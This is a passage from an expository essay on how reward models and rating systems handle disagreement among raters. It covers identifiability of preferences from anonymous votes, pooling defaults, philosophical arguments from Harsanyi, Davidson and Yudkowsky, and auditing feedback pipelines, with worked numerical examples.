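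The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time, and in October 2022 it made notes visible to all its US users. The model also estimates each viewpoint relative to everyone else's, so changes in the notes and raters could move the estimates even if nobody conformed. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons of controversial and other topics don't identify the cause.

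They propose weighting raters by stability instead of agreement. The system would fit the model once, measure how widely each person's ratings scatter around its predictions, and refit it with more weight on those whose ratings scatter less. A rater who consistently dissents would keep their influence. On data from 2023 and 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. They did not test whether raters would behave differently under the new rule.

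Goyal and colleagues object to weights of this kind because partisans are easy to predict. So is someone who marks every note as helpful. In their data, raters with more extreme viewpoints got sharply higher weights. Raters whose opinions don't fit on one line seem erratic and lose influence. If Andreou and Sirivianos are right about the second axis, these raters would include people who disagree with their own political camp about trusting institutions.

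Goyal and colleagues' alternative estimates how closely each person's ratings follow the notes' helpfulness scores, after removing the effects of leniency and viewpoint, and gives more influence to people whose ratings follow the scores closely. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard method to reach the same accuracy, and it reduced the effect of simulated attacks on targeted notes by 8% to 39%. Accuracy here means closeness to each method's own later estimates, so a method could score well by settling quickly on a wrong answer. But in simulations where the researchers knew each note's true helpfulness, the alternative's estimates were also closer to the true values than the standard method's.

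This remedy needs a default for raters with short records. Goyal and colleagues start everyone with ordinary influence and reduce it if their ratings don't follow the scores. They note that a platform could instead start people near zero and make them earn influence, which would resist manipulation better but probably take longer to reach a verdict. Their method still judges raters against a score based on other people's ratings. Political dissenters have some protection because the viewpoint term accounts for their disagreement, but someone who dissents for a reason the model leaves out may lose influence unless later raters agree with them.

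## When the data can overturn the default, and when they cannot

Community Notes can detect opposed camps because it links each rater's ratings across many notes. Standard training data for reward models doesn't record which votes came from the same person. Whether such anonymous votes can overturn a default depends on identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if a builder could in principle recover it from unlimited data of the kind collected. If two different populations would produce exactly the same data, collecting more of it can't show which one is real.

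### Populations that produce the same votes

Suppose a builder wants to know whether a new answer is better than the current one. In population A, 70% of people gain 1 from the new answer and 30% lose 3. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the new answer is worse on average. In population B, everyone gains about 0.104.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who gain 1 pick the new answer 73.1% of the time, and people who lose 3 pick it 4.7% of the time. In population A, the new answer therefore wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6% of votes. In population B, everyone picks it 52.6% of the time. If each person votes once, anonymously, the two populations produce data with the same distribution. A builder who considers them equally likely before seeing any votes should still consider them equally likely after a million. A builder who fits a single Bradley–Terry model gets a gain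 of 0.104 even if the population is A.

Two independent votes from each person would distinguish population A from population B. Both votes favour the new answer 37.5% of the time in A and 27.7% of the time in B, because people in A are more consistent. About 50 people voting twice each would usually be enough to tell which population they come from.

But two votes per person can't distinguish A from a third population, C, in which half of people gain 1.65 and half lose 1.31.

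| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in value | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| One vote favours the new answer | 52.6% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Two votes both favour it | 37.5% | 27.7% | 37.5% |
| Three votes all favour it | 27.4% | 14.6% | 30.0% |

The builder needs a third vote from each person to find out whether the new answer is worse on average, as in A, or better, as in C.

### What anonymous votes leave open

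Shirali and colleagues prove that when votes carry no information about who cast them, no method can learn from those votes how answers rank by average value. This holds with as few as two answers and two types of person, and for any continuous link between values and choices, not only the Bradley–Terry formula.

The second result is that no M-estimator can recover τ² from anonymous votes. Here τ² measures how much the gap in value between two answers varies from person to person. M-estimators choose the values that minimize total loss over the data, and they include the usual way of fitting reward models. Partial pooling needs a value for τ², so a builder with only anonymous votes would have to assume one.

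Anonymous votes can sometimes show that people differ, because win rates among three or more answers may break the Bradley–Terry multiplication rule. A builder who assumes more about the population can also learn more from the votes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that if there are exactly two types of person, each following a Bradley–Terry model, anonymous votes on at least five answers determine both types' scores, except in rare special cases.

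Counting equations and unknowns shows why five answers can be enough when four can't. Five answers form ten pairs, which give ten win rates. From these the builder has to find nine numbers: four score gaps for each of the two types, and the share of people who belong to the first. Four answers give only six win rates for seven unknowns. By the same count, three types would require at least seven answers. The proof treats the win rates as known exactly, but a builder has only estimates of them. A builder who assumes two types when there are three may also get precise scores for two types that don't exist.

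Shirali and colleagues' own remedy requires only a record that two judgments came from the same person. The builder takes the share of people who would pick the new answer twice and subtracts the square of its win rate. If everyone had the same chance of picking it, the result would be zero. In population A it is 0.375 − 0.526² = 0.098. Dividing this by the squared slope of the Bradley–Terry curve estimates how much the score gap varies between people. Shirali and colleagues use that estimate to correct DPO's training loss. In a simulation with three equally common types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average value.

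They present this correction as a first approximation, and it can mislead. For population A, it moves the estimated gain from 0.10 to 0.17, further from the true figure of −0.20. An estimate of 0.17 would be right for population C, but no correction that relies on two votes per person could be right for both populations.

### How many repeated votes are enough

Aiyer and Shao asked how many times each person must compare the same two chatbots on the same task before a builder can rank chatbots by average value. They proved that this number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two chatbots. If Δ becomes ten times smaller, each person must cast only a fixed number of extra votes.

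Aiyer and Shao prove that fewer votes are not enough by extending the comparison of populations A and C. Let p be one person's chance of picking the first chatbot. With d votes from each person, the builder can learn the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d across people, but nothing else about how p varies. For any d, they construct two populations that have the same averages but rank the chatbots in opposite orders. The difference between the chatbots' average values in such populations must shrink as d grows, so each extra vote lets the builder rank chatbots that are closer in average value.

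The obvious method needs far more votes. It estimates each person's score gap from that person's votes, caps the estimate at the largest gap considered possible, and averages over people. If someone's true gap is at the cap, the estimate can be too low but never too high, so the errors don't cancel. This bias shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per person, so a difference ten times smaller would require about a hundred times as many votes from each person.

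One of their better methods replaces each person's estimate with the difference between two sums. The first sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, with one term per vote for the first chatbot, and the second is the same for votes for the other. Six votes against two give 2.45 − 1.50 = 0.95. The result stays finite even when a person's votes are unanimous, and its bias shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. For population A with unlimited people, the average is still positive with seven votes per person but turns negative, as it should, with eight.

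Another method randomly chooses how many votes to use from each person, usually one or two but occasionally many. It gives the later votes extra weight because they are rarer. In simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 votes per person per task. The total number of votes could therefore be modest, but a few people would still have to judge the same thing many times. Halving Δ also requires roughly four times as many people, however often each one votes.

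### Whether repeated votes are independent

All of these results assume that a person's repeated votes are independent draws with the same probabilities, but a rater who remembers the first vote may repeat it. Suppose people in population B copy their first vote 39% of the time and otherwise judge afresh. Both votes then favour the new answer 37.5% of the time, as in population A. A builder who assumed independence would conclude that people in B differ, although they all have the same weak preference.

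The first vote may also create the preference that the second one expresses. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that people can form preferences while answering questions about them, and other work in which a few unrepresentative examples biased people's later preferences. A rater who had no view on long answers might then develop one during the session and hold it consistently afterwards. The builder could infer little from that consistency about what the rater wanted before the session.

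Longer gaps between repeats reduce the effect of memory but give people more time to change their minds. If people in population A changed their views between votes, they would look less consistent, and the builder would underestimate how much they differ from one another at any one time. The builder could compare short and long gaps to see how much timing matters, but this wouldn't show how much of a change over the longer gap came from forgetting and how much from reconsidering.

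### Response times and anchor labels

Builders can avoid needing repeat votes from each person by recording how long each vote takes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this extra data can make the average value identifiable, even from one anonymous vote per person. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. A stronger preference makes the evidence accumulate faster, so the person decides sooner.

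In population A, most votes against the new answer come from people who lose 3 and decide quickly. Under this model, votes against it take about 20% less time on average than votes for it. In population B, both take equally long. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time that makes the weighted votes average to the true mean preference. On data from people choosing between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, their method matched one that was given the threshold in advance. A method that used only the choices stayed biased no matter how much data it used.

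The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, though the builder doesn't need to know what it is. If some people are more cautious than others, a slow vote could mean a weak preference or a cautious person. Chatbot answers also take time to read, so Echenique and colleagues need an adjustment to separate reading time from decision time. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody can apply the method to their existing data.

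Anchor labels are another option. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study reward models that give each answer a mean score and a variance, assuming its scores follow a bell curve. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how much people disagree. They therefore add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, one for whether its value exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold.

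Suppose "acceptable" means a score of at least 0 and "good" a score of at least 1. If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two percentages are enough to find both the mean and the standard deviation, even if the builder doesn't know who gave which label.

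This works only if "good" means the same thing to every rater. Raters differ a lot in leniency, as the PRISM ratings showed, and the model would count those differences as disagreement about the answer. The model also assumes a bell curve, which would be wrong for a population made up of two separate groups, like A.

In their experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues generated anchor labels from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges, rather than collecting them from the raters. Their method improved reward models and the chatbots trained on them across four datasets, so the labels were useful for training. But labels from these sources can't establish that the estimated variance matches how much people disagree.

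### Different values or different mistakes

Suppose the builder overcomes all these problems and learns everyone's exact chance of picking the new answer. In population A, 30% of people turn it down 95% of the time. They may want something different from the rest, or they may want the same thing and wrongly believe that the new answer doesn't provide it. Repeating the question won't show which is true if the mistake is as stable as a preference.

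Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. Every reward function fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

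If Ana always picks long answers, at least three explanations fit:

- She wants long answers and picks what she wants.
- She wants short answers and always picks the opposite of what she wants.
- She doesn't care about length and picks long answers out of habit.

We would normally dismiss the second explanation as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simple explanations could justify dismissing it. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that reversing both the wants and the planner adds very little to the program, so an explanation and its reversed version are about equally simple. Explanations like the third, in which the person wants nothing, are close to the simplest possible.

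This part of the argument is less secure than the one-line proof. Explanations that are "about equally simple" can still differ slightly in length, and under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit of program halves an explanation's plausibility. If the mirror image took ten more bits, it would be about a thousand times less plausible. But the difference depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than explanations like the third. Human values could be complicated and still be part of the shortest program for human behaviour.

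People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, such as that others usually try to get what they want. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a value-learning system needs some too.

### Assumptions and evidence that can separate them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to tell what the person wants, because someone who consistently seeks a goal behaves just like someone who consistently fails to avoid it. They therefore also assumed either that the person comes close to achieving their goals, or that the observer knows what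 the person wants in some of the tasks.

They tested both versions on simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning the bias sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that learned the bias planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them. Better networks might reduce that loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions.

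A feedback pipeline could use the second version by including questions with known answers. If Ana picks long, wrong answers over short, correct ones in arithmetic, she probably mistakes length for accuracy. The builder could then discount her preference for length elsewhere, if they assume she makes the same mistake there. Shah and colleagues call this kind of assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Ana might misjudge arithmetic and still have good reasons for wanting detailed travel advice.

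A correct model of someone's mistakes can make their values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their route doesn't show their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against assuming that all feedback is equally rational. It reports that adjusting this assumption produces better reward models, even when the system detects biases imperfectly. Such a system still needs a prior idea of what counts as a bias.

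An observer can also intervene instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while the observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, but the user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes. The user then perceives a success rate of 70%, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the user is biased should still think so after watching any number of choices.

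Deliberately making an option fail can provably expose confirmation bias. After enough failures in a row, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user who discounts disappointing results keeps choosing it. The test cannot distinguish an unbiased user from one who sometimes overlooks successes but always recognises failures, because both perceive the forced failures correctly. In a chatbot, the test could mean giving people bad answers on purpose, which a builder might reasonably refuse to do.

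Evidence about how people decide may help when their choices alone can't show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. Alice may want to win money and think, from the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her call fits both explanations, although the two motives are opposites. If we could see that she had calculated from the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money. The closest equivalent for a pipeline is to ask raters for their reasons, which assumes that they know their reasons and report them honestly.

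Without such evidence, even unlimited votes from population A are consistent with at least three conclusions. If people's values really differ, the new answer is worth −0.2 on average. If everyone wants the same thing, it is worth 1 to everyone if the 30% are mistaken, and −3 if the 70% are. The votes are the same in all three cases, so the builder's default determines the score.

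## Which default fails worse for value learning

If the default can determine the score, a builder should know how much harm each default does when it is wrong. For numerical ratings, a short formula gives the amount.

### The expected error of each default

Suppose again that people rate answers from 0 to 100, that four ratings per person give a sampling variance V of 100, and that the builder knows the overall mean. The estimate gives weight w to a person's own average and the rest to the overall mean. Fairall and Glinnan show that its expected squared error, averaged over people, is:

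w²V + (1 − w)²τ²

The first part is noise that gets into the estimate, and the second is real difference that the estimate leaves out.

| Method | Error if τ² = 400 | Error if τ² = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling (w = 0) | 400 | 25 |
| No pooling (w = 1) | 100 | 100 |
| Best partial pooling | 80 (w = 0.8) | 20 (w = 0.2) |

Without pooling, the error is V, however much people differ. In this example V is 400 divided by the number of ratings per person, so it falls to 25 with 16 ratings and to 4 with 100. With complete pooling, the error is τ², which more ratings do not reduce. More data therefore reduces the error from wrongly presuming difference, but not the error from wrongly presuming agreement. However, many people supply very little data. With one rating each, V is 400, and if τ² is 25, no pooling has 16 times the error of complete pooling.

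Most builders who think about the choice will pool partially, so their more likely mistake is to assume the wrong τ². A builder who assumes 25 when the truth is 400 gets an error of 260 instead of 80, and one who assumes 400 when the truth is 25 gets 65 instead of 20. Both mistakes multiply the lowest achievable error by 3.25, but the first adds 180 and the second adds 45. Using w instead of the best weight w* adds (w − w*)² × (V + τ²) to the error, where τ² is the true value. Both builders miss the best weight by 0.6, which adds more error when people differ more because the true τ² is larger.

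A builder who is unsure about τ² should use its probability-weighted average, because the error for any fixed weight is linear in τ². For example, if the builder thinks τ² has an 80% chance of being 25 and a 20% chance of being 400, they should act as if it were 100 and give each person's own ratings half the weight. Even a modest chance of large differences is therefore enough to move the default well away from agreement.

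These figures assume that a person's average over unlimited ratings is what that person values. Suppose instead that everyone values an answer at 50, but each person consistently misjudges it, with a standard deviation of 20 points across people. The ratings would look the same as when τ² is 400. No pooling would have an error of 500, because it keeps each person's mistake as well as the noise, and more ratings could reduce it only to 400. Complete pooling would have no error if the mistakes cancel out. The arithmetic supports presuming difference only if people's stable differences in judgment are differences in what they want.

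### The case for presuming difference

A builder can combine separate records later but can't undo the combination. If Chua and colleagues had kept only the most accepted of the three answers to each of their 107 prompts, the answer in position A would have won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times, so C would look marginal. The full record shows that a majority of raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Some of A's lead may come from how ties were settled, since answers often tie when there are only three raters, but nobody could have learned this from the list of winners.

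This is a good argument for keeping detailed records but a weaker one for presuming difference when fitting the model, because a builder can record who gave each judgment and still pool completely. Linking judgments to people also creates a privacy risk, and asking the same people again leaves less money for new raters. With a budget of 3,000 ratings, a builder could collect one from each of 3,000 people or three from each of 1,000. Only the second plan shows how much people differ, but its estimate of the overall mean is less precise, with a variance 12% higher if τ² is 25 and twice as high if τ² is 400.

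Complete pooling also makes its largest errors on the people furthest from the overall mean. Fairall and Glinnan prove that it improves on a person's own average only if that person's squared distance from the overall mean is less than V, which in the example means within 10 points. Even when τ² is only 25 and complete pooling is much better on average, about one person in 22 lies further out. For these people, the average squared error is 144 under complete pooling, compared with 100 from their own ratings.

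The effect is larger when the unusual people form a group. Suppose 95% of people value an answer at 50 and 5% value it at 80, with V still at 100.

| Method | Error for the 95% | Error for the 5% | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 2 | 812 | 43 |
| Best single weight (w = 0.3) | 10 | 408 | 30 |
| No pooling | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A builder who looks only at the last column will choose partial pooling without seeing the 408. Complete pooling also looks much better than no pooling in that column, even though its estimate for the minority is 28.5 points too low.

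But V is large when labels are few, and without pooling everyone's estimate has that variance. Among 100 such people, switching from complete pooling to no pooling would reduce the squared errors of the five by about 3,600 in total and increase those of the other 95 by about 9,300. Whether that trade is fair depends on how to weigh people, and an average can't settle this because it ignores who bears the error. A builder could reasonably accept small errors for many to avoid a large one for a few. But presuming difference also burdens some people more than others. The estimate for someone who has given one rating has a sampling variance of 400, compared with 25 for someone who has given 16. Newcomers and people with little time for feedback would get the worst estimates, and an overall average would hide that too.

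Training can then enlarge whatever errors the scores contain. The thousand raters who chose short answers 70% of the time gave short answers a lead of 0.85. Training multiplies the odds of a short answer by e^(0.85 × k), where k is again higher when the penalty on drifting is weaker. If the chatbot originally wrote short and long answers equally often, it will write short ones 70% of the time at k = 1, matching the raters' choices. At k = 5, it will write them 99% of the time, so people who prefer long answers will rarely get one.

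But training also amplifies noise. If Ana picked three long answers by chance, a personal model might still put her probability of preferring a long answer at 59%. At k = 5, she would then get long answers 86% of the time, though she usually prefers short ones. This weakens the argument for presuming difference. However, Ana can correct a personal model by picking short answers from then on, while in a pooled model her corrections are a few votes among thousands.

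### Shared tastes as a working assumption

A well-known defence of presuming agreement comes from economics. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They said this could not be proved directly, but defended it as the more productive assumption. They called assumed differences in taste a "convenient crutch" for an analysis that has got stuck. Without it, an economist trying to explain a difference in behaviour has to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes, including hidden ones such as the value of people's time.

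In their theory, people want goods for what they can produce from them with time and skill, not for the goods themselves. Someone who has heard a lot of good music gets more out of each hour of listening. Because appreciating music now takes less time, that person consumes more appreciation even though their tastes haven't changed. Similarly, Ana may want to understand the subject just as much as everyone else, but need a longer explanation because she is new to it.

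Assuming that people share the same tastes doesn't justify giving an answer the same score for everyone. If Ana needs more explanation, a chatbot should give her a longer answer even though she has the same tastes as other people. A reward model that is given only the question and the answer can't take her knowledge into account. A builder who followed Stigler and Becker would have to record what raters know and are trying to do, and let the scores depend on both.

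The evidence against shared tastes is suggestive but can't refute them. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, used the same framework in an experiment that randomly changed people's opportunities. They found considerable differences between individuals in risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence, but a defender of shared tastes could always attribute these to earlier experience. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) objects that economics can't do without tastes, partly because morally acceptable arrangements have to be compromises between conflicting preferences. This matters for value learning because a builder who has assumed there are no conflicts can't look for a compromise.

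An economist who assumes that people agree has a reason to keep investigating why they behave differently, but a builder who fits one reward model to everyone usually treats the remaining differences as noise and stops investigating them.

### Harsanyi on the similarity of persons

The economist John Harsanyi defended a presumption of similarity that allows tastes to differ. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) starts with someone who has a spare concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi holds that a person's satisfaction depends on their situation and on traits that come from their genes, education and experience. He assumes that these traits explain all the differences between people, so the function that links traits to satisfaction is the same for everyone.

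In small-area estimation, Harsanyi's presumption corresponds to predicting from known characteristics with no individual effect left over. If the builder knows all the traits, τ², the variance of that individual effect, is zero. But a builder who knows only raters' ages and countries will see the effects of the unmeasured traits as differences between people of the same age and country. Even if the presumption is true, the builder may therefore need a large τ² in practice.

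Harsanyi expects the most mistakes when we judge people from very different cultural and social backgrounds. He thinks sceptics exaggerate the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities, but he is less confident about cultural tastes. An outsider who sees nothing in an esoteric form of abstract art may be unable to tell whether its admirers enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. It is therefore safer to presume that people are similar in their reactions to hunger or injury than in their taste in poetry.

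An earlier version of the argument, from a 1955 paper by Harsanyi, places the burden of proof on anyone who claims a difference. Harsanyi argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect, it is gratuitous to assume a hidden difference between them. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the philosopher Donald Davidson accepts this principle for the sake of argument but denies that it applies to comparisons of how strongly two people want something. One of Harsanyi's examples is a worker who accepts a lower wage than another because a stronger physique makes the work less unpleasant. Each worker's choices at different wages show what that worker will accept. But we would predict the same choices if we doubled every number on one worker's scale of satisfaction, so the choices are no evidence that the two scales match.

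Even if we accept Harsanyi's principle, it applies only to people whose behaviour we have seen and found to be alike, but we need defaults for people whose behaviour nobody has seen or who have given only three votes.

### Davidson on charity and common ground

Davidson has a separate argument that people must share a good deal. He considers an interpreter who has to learn a stranger's language without a dictionary. What the stranger's words mean depends on what the stranger believes and wants, and the interpreter doesn't know any of these yet. The interpreter can start only by assuming that the stranger is mostly coherent and mostly right about obvious things. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Somebody with a false belief about a disease, for example, must also have many true beliefs about diseases, or we would have no reason to think that the false belief was about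 a disease. Davidson extends the principle to values and holds that an interpreter must find enough common values "to give point to our differences". He adds that this does not mean pretending that people agree.

We can describe the two raters' disagreement about the 81-year-old driver as one about values only because both understand what a crash is, think injuries are bad and see some value in an old man's independence. They agree on nearly everything except how to weigh the risk of injury against his independence. But builders mostly ask raters about such trade-offs, since there is little point in paying people to say whether crashes are bad. Davidson's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a small τ² on the questions that appear in feedback data.

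Charity supports presuming a shared background, but it also counts against dismissing disagreement with the majority as noise. On Davidson's view, we should doubt an interpretation that makes someone seem persistently irrational. If Ana kept choosing long answers for months, a charitable builder would look for a reason before calling her choices errors.

### Noise, manipulation and simplicity

Pooling dilutes bad data. In the earlier example, 900 laypeople valued detailed medical answers at 50 on average, and 100 nurses valued them at 80. If an attacker adds 20 fake nurses who rate every such answer at zero, a separate estimate for nurses falls from 80 to 67, while the overall mean falls only from 53 to 52. The risk of manipulation is therefore a reason to pool a small group's estimate with others.

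For real nurses, though, the overall mean was 27 points too low before the attack, while the separate estimate is 13 points too low after it. Pooling would protect them from the attacker but give them a larger error. If the pipeline estimated each person's views separately, a fake account's ratings would affect only the answers that account receives. The manipulation argument for pooling is strongest for small groups whose views differ little from everyone else's.

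The remaining argument for presuming agreement is simplicity. One score per answer requires fewer estimates and less data about people, and outsiders can inspect a single model more easily than thousands of personal ones. This is a good reason to start with a shared model, but not to keep it after evidence of differences appears. If a builder sets τ² to exactly zero, no evidence can change the presumption that people agree. The single score is also less simple than it looks, because when raters differ it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that perhaps nobody chose.

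### Yudkowsky's asymmetry between yes and no

The arguments so far concern estimates, but a builder also has to decide how much agreement a system needs before it acts, which can vary by action. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed such a rule for a hypothetical AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act on these extrapolated wishes only where they cohere, meaning that many people share them strongly and few strongly oppose them.

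In this proposal, opposition should break coherence more easily than support creates it. Steering humanity towards one particular future requires more consensus than ruling one out. Yudkowsky also wants uncertainty to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify urging people to eat cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely.

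The default therefore depends on the action. The AI presumes that people differ until it finds strong agreement if it is steering them towards something, but it needs much less agreement to prevent something. The designers of Community Notes similarly set a high bar for publication because they thought that showing a bad note was worse than withholding a good one.

Unequal stakes would justify Yudkowsky's rule. Suppose that acting on a wish gains G if people share it and loses L if they don't. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance that they share it exceeds L/(L + G). When the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, that threshold is 90%. When the two are equal, it is 50%, and the rule loses this justification. The rule is therefore more convincing for irreversible decisions about humanity's future than for the length of a chatbot's answer.

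Ordinary votes may not contain the information needed to apply the rule. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Suppose 60% of raters slightly favour an action, by a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.4, while 10% oppose it by a gap of 4 and the other 30% pick at random. The action is bad on average, because 0.6 × 0.4 is less than 0.1 × 4. Yet it wins 51% of the votes, so a single reward model fitted to them would give it the higher score. To detect the strong opposition, a builder would need repeated judgments from each person, and would then have to assume that one person's consistency is comparable to another's, which is also open to Davidson's objection to Harsanyi.

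A rule that makes "no" easier than "yes" is also objectionable in principle, because it favours the status quo, and inaction can hurt people too. If a tenth of the public strongly objected to information about contraception, a chatbot that let them block it would fail everyone who needed it. Yudkowsky's proposal would first discount objections that people would drop if they knew more, but a feedback pipeline has only their present judgments. Leaving a question pending is also harder for a chatbot than for Yudkowsky's AI, because a refusal is itself a reply and sometimes harmful.

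### Four kinds of question

For facts, a builder should presume one right answer. Presuming difference is worse here than the first table suggests, because more data from a person who holds a false belief only raise the model's confidence in that belief. Apparent factual disagreement can still come from two readings of a question. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Raters who choose different dates may accept both facts, so a good answer gives everyone both dates.

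For style, it is reasonable to presume that people differ, with enough pooling to avoid treating three picks as a settled taste. The stakes are low and the data are plentiful. Ana can always ask for a shorter answer, so neither default does much lasting damage. The main risk is assuming too large a τ², since the best tests of personal reward models found little benefit from personal weights once a model included what most people want.

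Contested moral questions are harder. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the pollster Merdeka Center, which asked young Malaysians whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups). Overall, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Support was 73% among Malay respondents, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A reward model fitted to the pooled answers would score support for the privileges only 0.02 higher than equal treatment. But with a very weak penalty for drifting (k = 100), an initially neutral chatbot would then support the privileges 89% of the time.

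Presuming that people think like their group does not solve the problem, because 27% of the Malay respondents and 35% of the East Malaysians did not share their group's majority view. People also gain little from a chatbot that repeats what their community is supposed to believe. A builder can instead model the public as divided and train the chatbot to set out both positions. This follows Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where people have not yet decided, although in this case many have decided and disagree.

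When a request could lead to serious harm, such as a question about how to override a nuclear reactor's controls, accurately estimating what the user wants doesn't settle what the chatbot should do, because the views of the other people who would bear the consequences matter too. The asymmetry between yes and no fits such cases best. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests that nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips, even if they agreed on little else. But agreeing on a general prohibition doesn't settle where it applies. For example, a limit on dosage information might prevent some poisonings but also leave a nurse without an answer.

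| Kind of question | Starting assumption | More serious mistake | When the builder is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | One right answer for each reading | Learning a false belief as if it were a preference | Check a source and state the reading |
| Style | Modest differences | Neither, if people can easily correct it | Ask the person |
| Contested morals | Real differences | Turning a narrow majority into the only view | Set out the main positions |
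| Serious harm | One limit for everyone | Letting one person's wish endanger others | Hold back and have somebody review it |

A single value of τ² can't suit all four. Suppose half of a pipeline's questions have a τ² of 4 and the other half 400, with V at 100. The best single weight, 0.67, gives an average error of 67, compared with 42 when each half has its own weight. The single weight raises the error from 80 to 89 on the questions where people differ a lot, and from 4 to 45 on those where they mostly agree. A builder who leaned towards agreement to protect the questions where people mostly agree would do far more damage to the questions where they differ.

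Separate defaults require somebody to sort the questions, and people will disagree about whether a given question is a contested moral one or a matter of serious harm. The question about the elderly driver involves a fact about licences, a choice of tone, a moral conflict and a danger to the public. If the sorting is wrong, a later builder can correct it using records that link judgments to people. For this reason, presuming agreement fails worse as a way of collecting data. But presuming difference without any pooling can easily fail worse as a way of estimating what Ana wants from three votes.

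## How to audit a pipeline's default

An outside auditor can find out what a pipeline assumes about differences between people, and whether its data support that assumption. The first two of the six steps below need only documents and counts, so an auditor can carry them out even if the company does not share its reward model.

### 1. Find where the default comes from

The auditor can start by following one disputed item from the raters' judgments to the training data. For example, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's public dataset of over 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Raters used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most with each other and averaged them. If those three still differed by more than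 2, they discarded the pair, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important.

Suppose five raters give a pair scores of 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3. The dataset records a 2, a clear preference for the second answer, and omits the two strong dissents. If only three people had judged the pair, with scores of 2, 2 and −2, the dataset would omit the whole pair. With five raters and two answers, at least three always pick the same answer, even if all five pick at random.

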